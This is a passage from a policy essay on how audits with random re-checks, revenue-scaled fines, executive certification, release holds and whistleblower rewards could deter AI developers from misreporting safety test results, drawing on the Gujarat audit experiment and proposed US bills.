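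For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants. For two years, about half the plants, chosen at random, had to use an auditor the researchers assigned. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of the work. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

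Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

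Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they cannot say how much of the improvement came from the re-checks. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, if plants still chose their own auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. The experiment does show that false reporting can fall sharply without any increase in the legal penalties.

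Current proposals for AI audits keep the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay their auditors, although the payment could not depend on the findings. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment of the largest developers to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but the bill does not require random re-checks. Brundage and colleagues call for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for urgent study of other ways to pay auditors.

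Random re-checks would lower the penalty needed to deter the $50 billion developer from lying. If officials repeated one safety result in five and could prove every lie they found, the penalty needed to deter a $500 million lie would fall from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. If they repeated one in three, the EU's existing maximum would be enough. Developers that lied more often would also be more likely to have a false result re-checked. If officials repeated one result in five, they would have a 67% chance of repeating at least one of a developer's five false results.

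### Fines scaled to revenue

A fixed cap that would ruin a start-up may be trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue. A cap set as a percentage of revenue avoids this problem, and the EU already uses one. In the United States, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliating against whistleblowers, but not for false reports. It would be odd to fine the $50 billion company at most $1 million for a false safety report but up to $500 million for retaliating against the person who exposed it.

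However, revenue is a poor measure of what a company gains by lying. A conglomerate with $400 billion in revenue could owe $12 billion for a lie worth $500 million, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue and an equally dangerous model could owe only $3 million. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by treating the percentage as a ceiling and telling courts to base the fine on the estimated gain. Setting a minimum for that ceiling, like the EU's €15 million, helps with small companies, though a fine of that size would not deter a start-up that expected to become very large.

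The percentage also has to be high enough, which in this example means 10% of revenue if the chance of punishment is one in ten. A developer that was losing money might not survive such a fine, so courts might hesitate to impose it.

### A signature from an executive

Making an executive sign the safety report would give someone at the company a personal reason to check it. The California Legislature dropped this idea from SB 1047 in 2024. The FRONTIER Act revives it but, for the largest developers, would have the head of the auditor's assessment team certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. This is useful, but the auditor knows less about the tests than the company's managers do.

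Personal fines would have to be enormous to deter a senior executive. Suppose an executive owns $500 million of the developer's shares, and releasing a model early raises their value by 1%, or $5 million. If the executive has a 2% chance of being punished, the fine would have to be $250 million to offset that gain. Prison or a ban from the industry is a more realistic threat.

The main difficulty is that no executive can check thousands of test runs, so one who relies on subordinates can plausibly claim that they lied. HealthSouth's chief executive made that defence successfully after certifying false accounts. The certificate would be harder to disown if it stated that the team followed the protocol, that the logs are complete and that the report lists every run, because an executive can verify these facts by asking. The law could also require the executive to take reasonable steps to check,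 as Britain does for senior bankers, so that prosecutors would not have to prove that the executive lied.

### Holding back releases and contracts

A regulator could stop a developer that lied from releasing its next model for a time. This penalty has an unusual advantage, which is that nobody has to estimate the gain in dollars. If a lie brings a release forward by one month, and each month is worth about the same, a hold deters the lie if it lasts at least

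1 ÷ the chance of punishment

months. At a chance of one in ten, that is ten months. At one in three, it is three.

None of the current American bills described here would impose such a hold for misreporting. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Trahan's summary, a provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, which the Secretary could renew only after a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

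Losing government contracts is a related threat. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of public purchasing, with strict requirements for health and defence. If federal contracts brought in $1 billion a year, half of it profit, losing them for three years would cost the developer $1.5 billion, the same as the EU's maximum fine. The threat would not deter a developer that did not sell to the government.

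Governments may be unwilling to carry out either threat because customers and agencies would lose access to a useful model, and a ten-month delay could permanently damage a company in a fast-moving industry. A milder version could follow the FDA's practice of freezing a company's drug applications, which it has used instead of debarment. A developer caught misreporting could not release its next model until an independent laboratory had repeated the safety tests. As under the FDA's policy, the regulator would not need a conviction, and an honest developer could end the hold quickly by passing the tests.

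### Rewards and protection for whistleblowers

Employees can see misconduct that an inspector would miss, such as a colleague deleting failed test runs. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) cites a study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, which found that employees had exposed 17% of 216 reported frauds at large American companies, more than the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), auditors or the media had.

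People who expose fraud often suffer for it. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found that 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers they studied faced retaliation from employers or others, and 43% to 57% suffered career harm. At least 87% seemed to act partly for moral reasons. Money played a role in only 27% of cases, but rewards were rarely available. The cases came from lists of well-known whistleblowers, so they leave out people who kept quiet or whom nobody believed.

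Beri and Baker propose paying AI whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, as the SEC does. According to the Institute for Law and AI, the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people, an average of about $5 million each. Because the reward is a share of the penalty, it works much better alongside large fines. If SB 53 used the same formula, a whistleblower whose tip led to the maximum penalty for one violation would receive $100,000 to $300,000, which may be less than an AI researcher earns in a year. The reward from a $1.5 billion fine would be at least $150 million.

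Protection has gaps too:

- SB 53's own protections apply to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.
- The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or a substantial danger to the public. Gitau and colleagues criticise it for leaving out violations of state AI laws, such as SB 53.
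- Researchers at outside testing organisations may notice that a developer is reporting its results selectively, but the federal bill does not clearly cover them. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone whom a developer gives access to a system under a written agreement.

People who report dangers, not just crimes, need protection because a developer can take serious risks without breaking the law. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* calls this protection the federal bill's defining feature. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gave the example of a company releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy, which might not break any law. SB 53 has since closed part of this gap by penalising large developers that do not follow their published frameworks.

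Easier reporting can also produce false alarms. Mechtenberg and colleagues tested this in a laboratory game in which an employer could cheat, an employee could report it, and a prosecutor decided whether to investigate. When any report protected the employee from dismissal, employees reported more misconduct, but unproductive employees also made unfounded reports to keep their jobs. Prosecutors investigated fewer reports, and cheating did not fall as the researchers had predicted. When protection depended on an investigation confirming the report, employees made fewer unfounded reports and employers cheated less.

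Applying that stricter rule to AI companies would be risky, because an employee with honest but incomplete evidence could lose their job for speaking up. It would be safer to protect anyone who reasonably believes what they report, and to pay rewards only out of collected penalties, so that an unfounded tip earns nothing. Complete logs would also help, because an employee could point to the missing runs and an investigator could check the claim quickly. Investigators would still need time to check claims, and Beri and Baker recommend giving them enough staff and money to sort good tips from bad ones.

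### A discount for prompt correction

Developers will sometimes discover after publication that a result was wrong, for instance because a new way of prompting the model reveals abilities the original testers missed. Brundage and colleagues suggest lower penalties for companies that promptly disclose and correct such problems. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers' assessors to report within seven days of finding that certain statements by the developer were no longer accurate.

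A dishonest developer could exploit such a discount by filing a false report, releasing its model, and correcting the report a month later, after profiting from the head start.

To prevent this, a regulator could waive the fine for a deliberate lie only if the developer confessed before releasing the model. After release, the developer would have to pay the fine and either give up the profit it made by releasing early or withdraw the model for as much time as the lie had saved. A developer that followed its protocol and kept its logs should be able to correct an honest mistake without a fine, because otherwise it would have a reason to stop looking for errors.

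### Would developers publish less?

Heavy penalties could make developers say less about safety. No study appears to have measured this effect for AI, but the reasoning is plausible.

As with the carmaker's optional test, the effect of a penalty depends mainly on whether the law punishes honest mistakes. Suppose publishing a result would earn a developer $5 million worth of customers' trust, and the result has a 2% chance of containing an error. A $1.5 billion fine for every error would cost $30 million on average, so the developer would withhold the result. If courts wrongly punished only one honest mistake in 50, the expected penalty would be $600,000, and the developer would publish. Under SB 53's $1 million cap, even automatic punishment would cost only $20,000 on average, so fear of that penalty is a weak reason to withhold the result.

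The FRONTIER Act limits the risk in another way, by banning false statements only in the reports that developers must publish for each new model. The ban would not cover voluntary research papers. But this leaves a loophole, because a developer could make bolder claims on its blog than in the official report. SB 53 covers false statements about catastrophic risk wherever the developer makes them.

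Vague reporting is harder to prevent than a failure to report. A lawyer who worries about liability will prefer "The model showed limited capability" to "The model solved 6 of 40 tasks". A law can counter this by requiring reports to state the number of tasks, attempts and successes, and by treating a missing number as a violation. The FRONTIER Act moves slightly in this direction by requiring machine-readable summaries.

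Heavier penalties could also tempt developers to run fewer tests, since SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to them. To prevent this, a regulator would have to require a minimum set of tests. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, which could include these tests.
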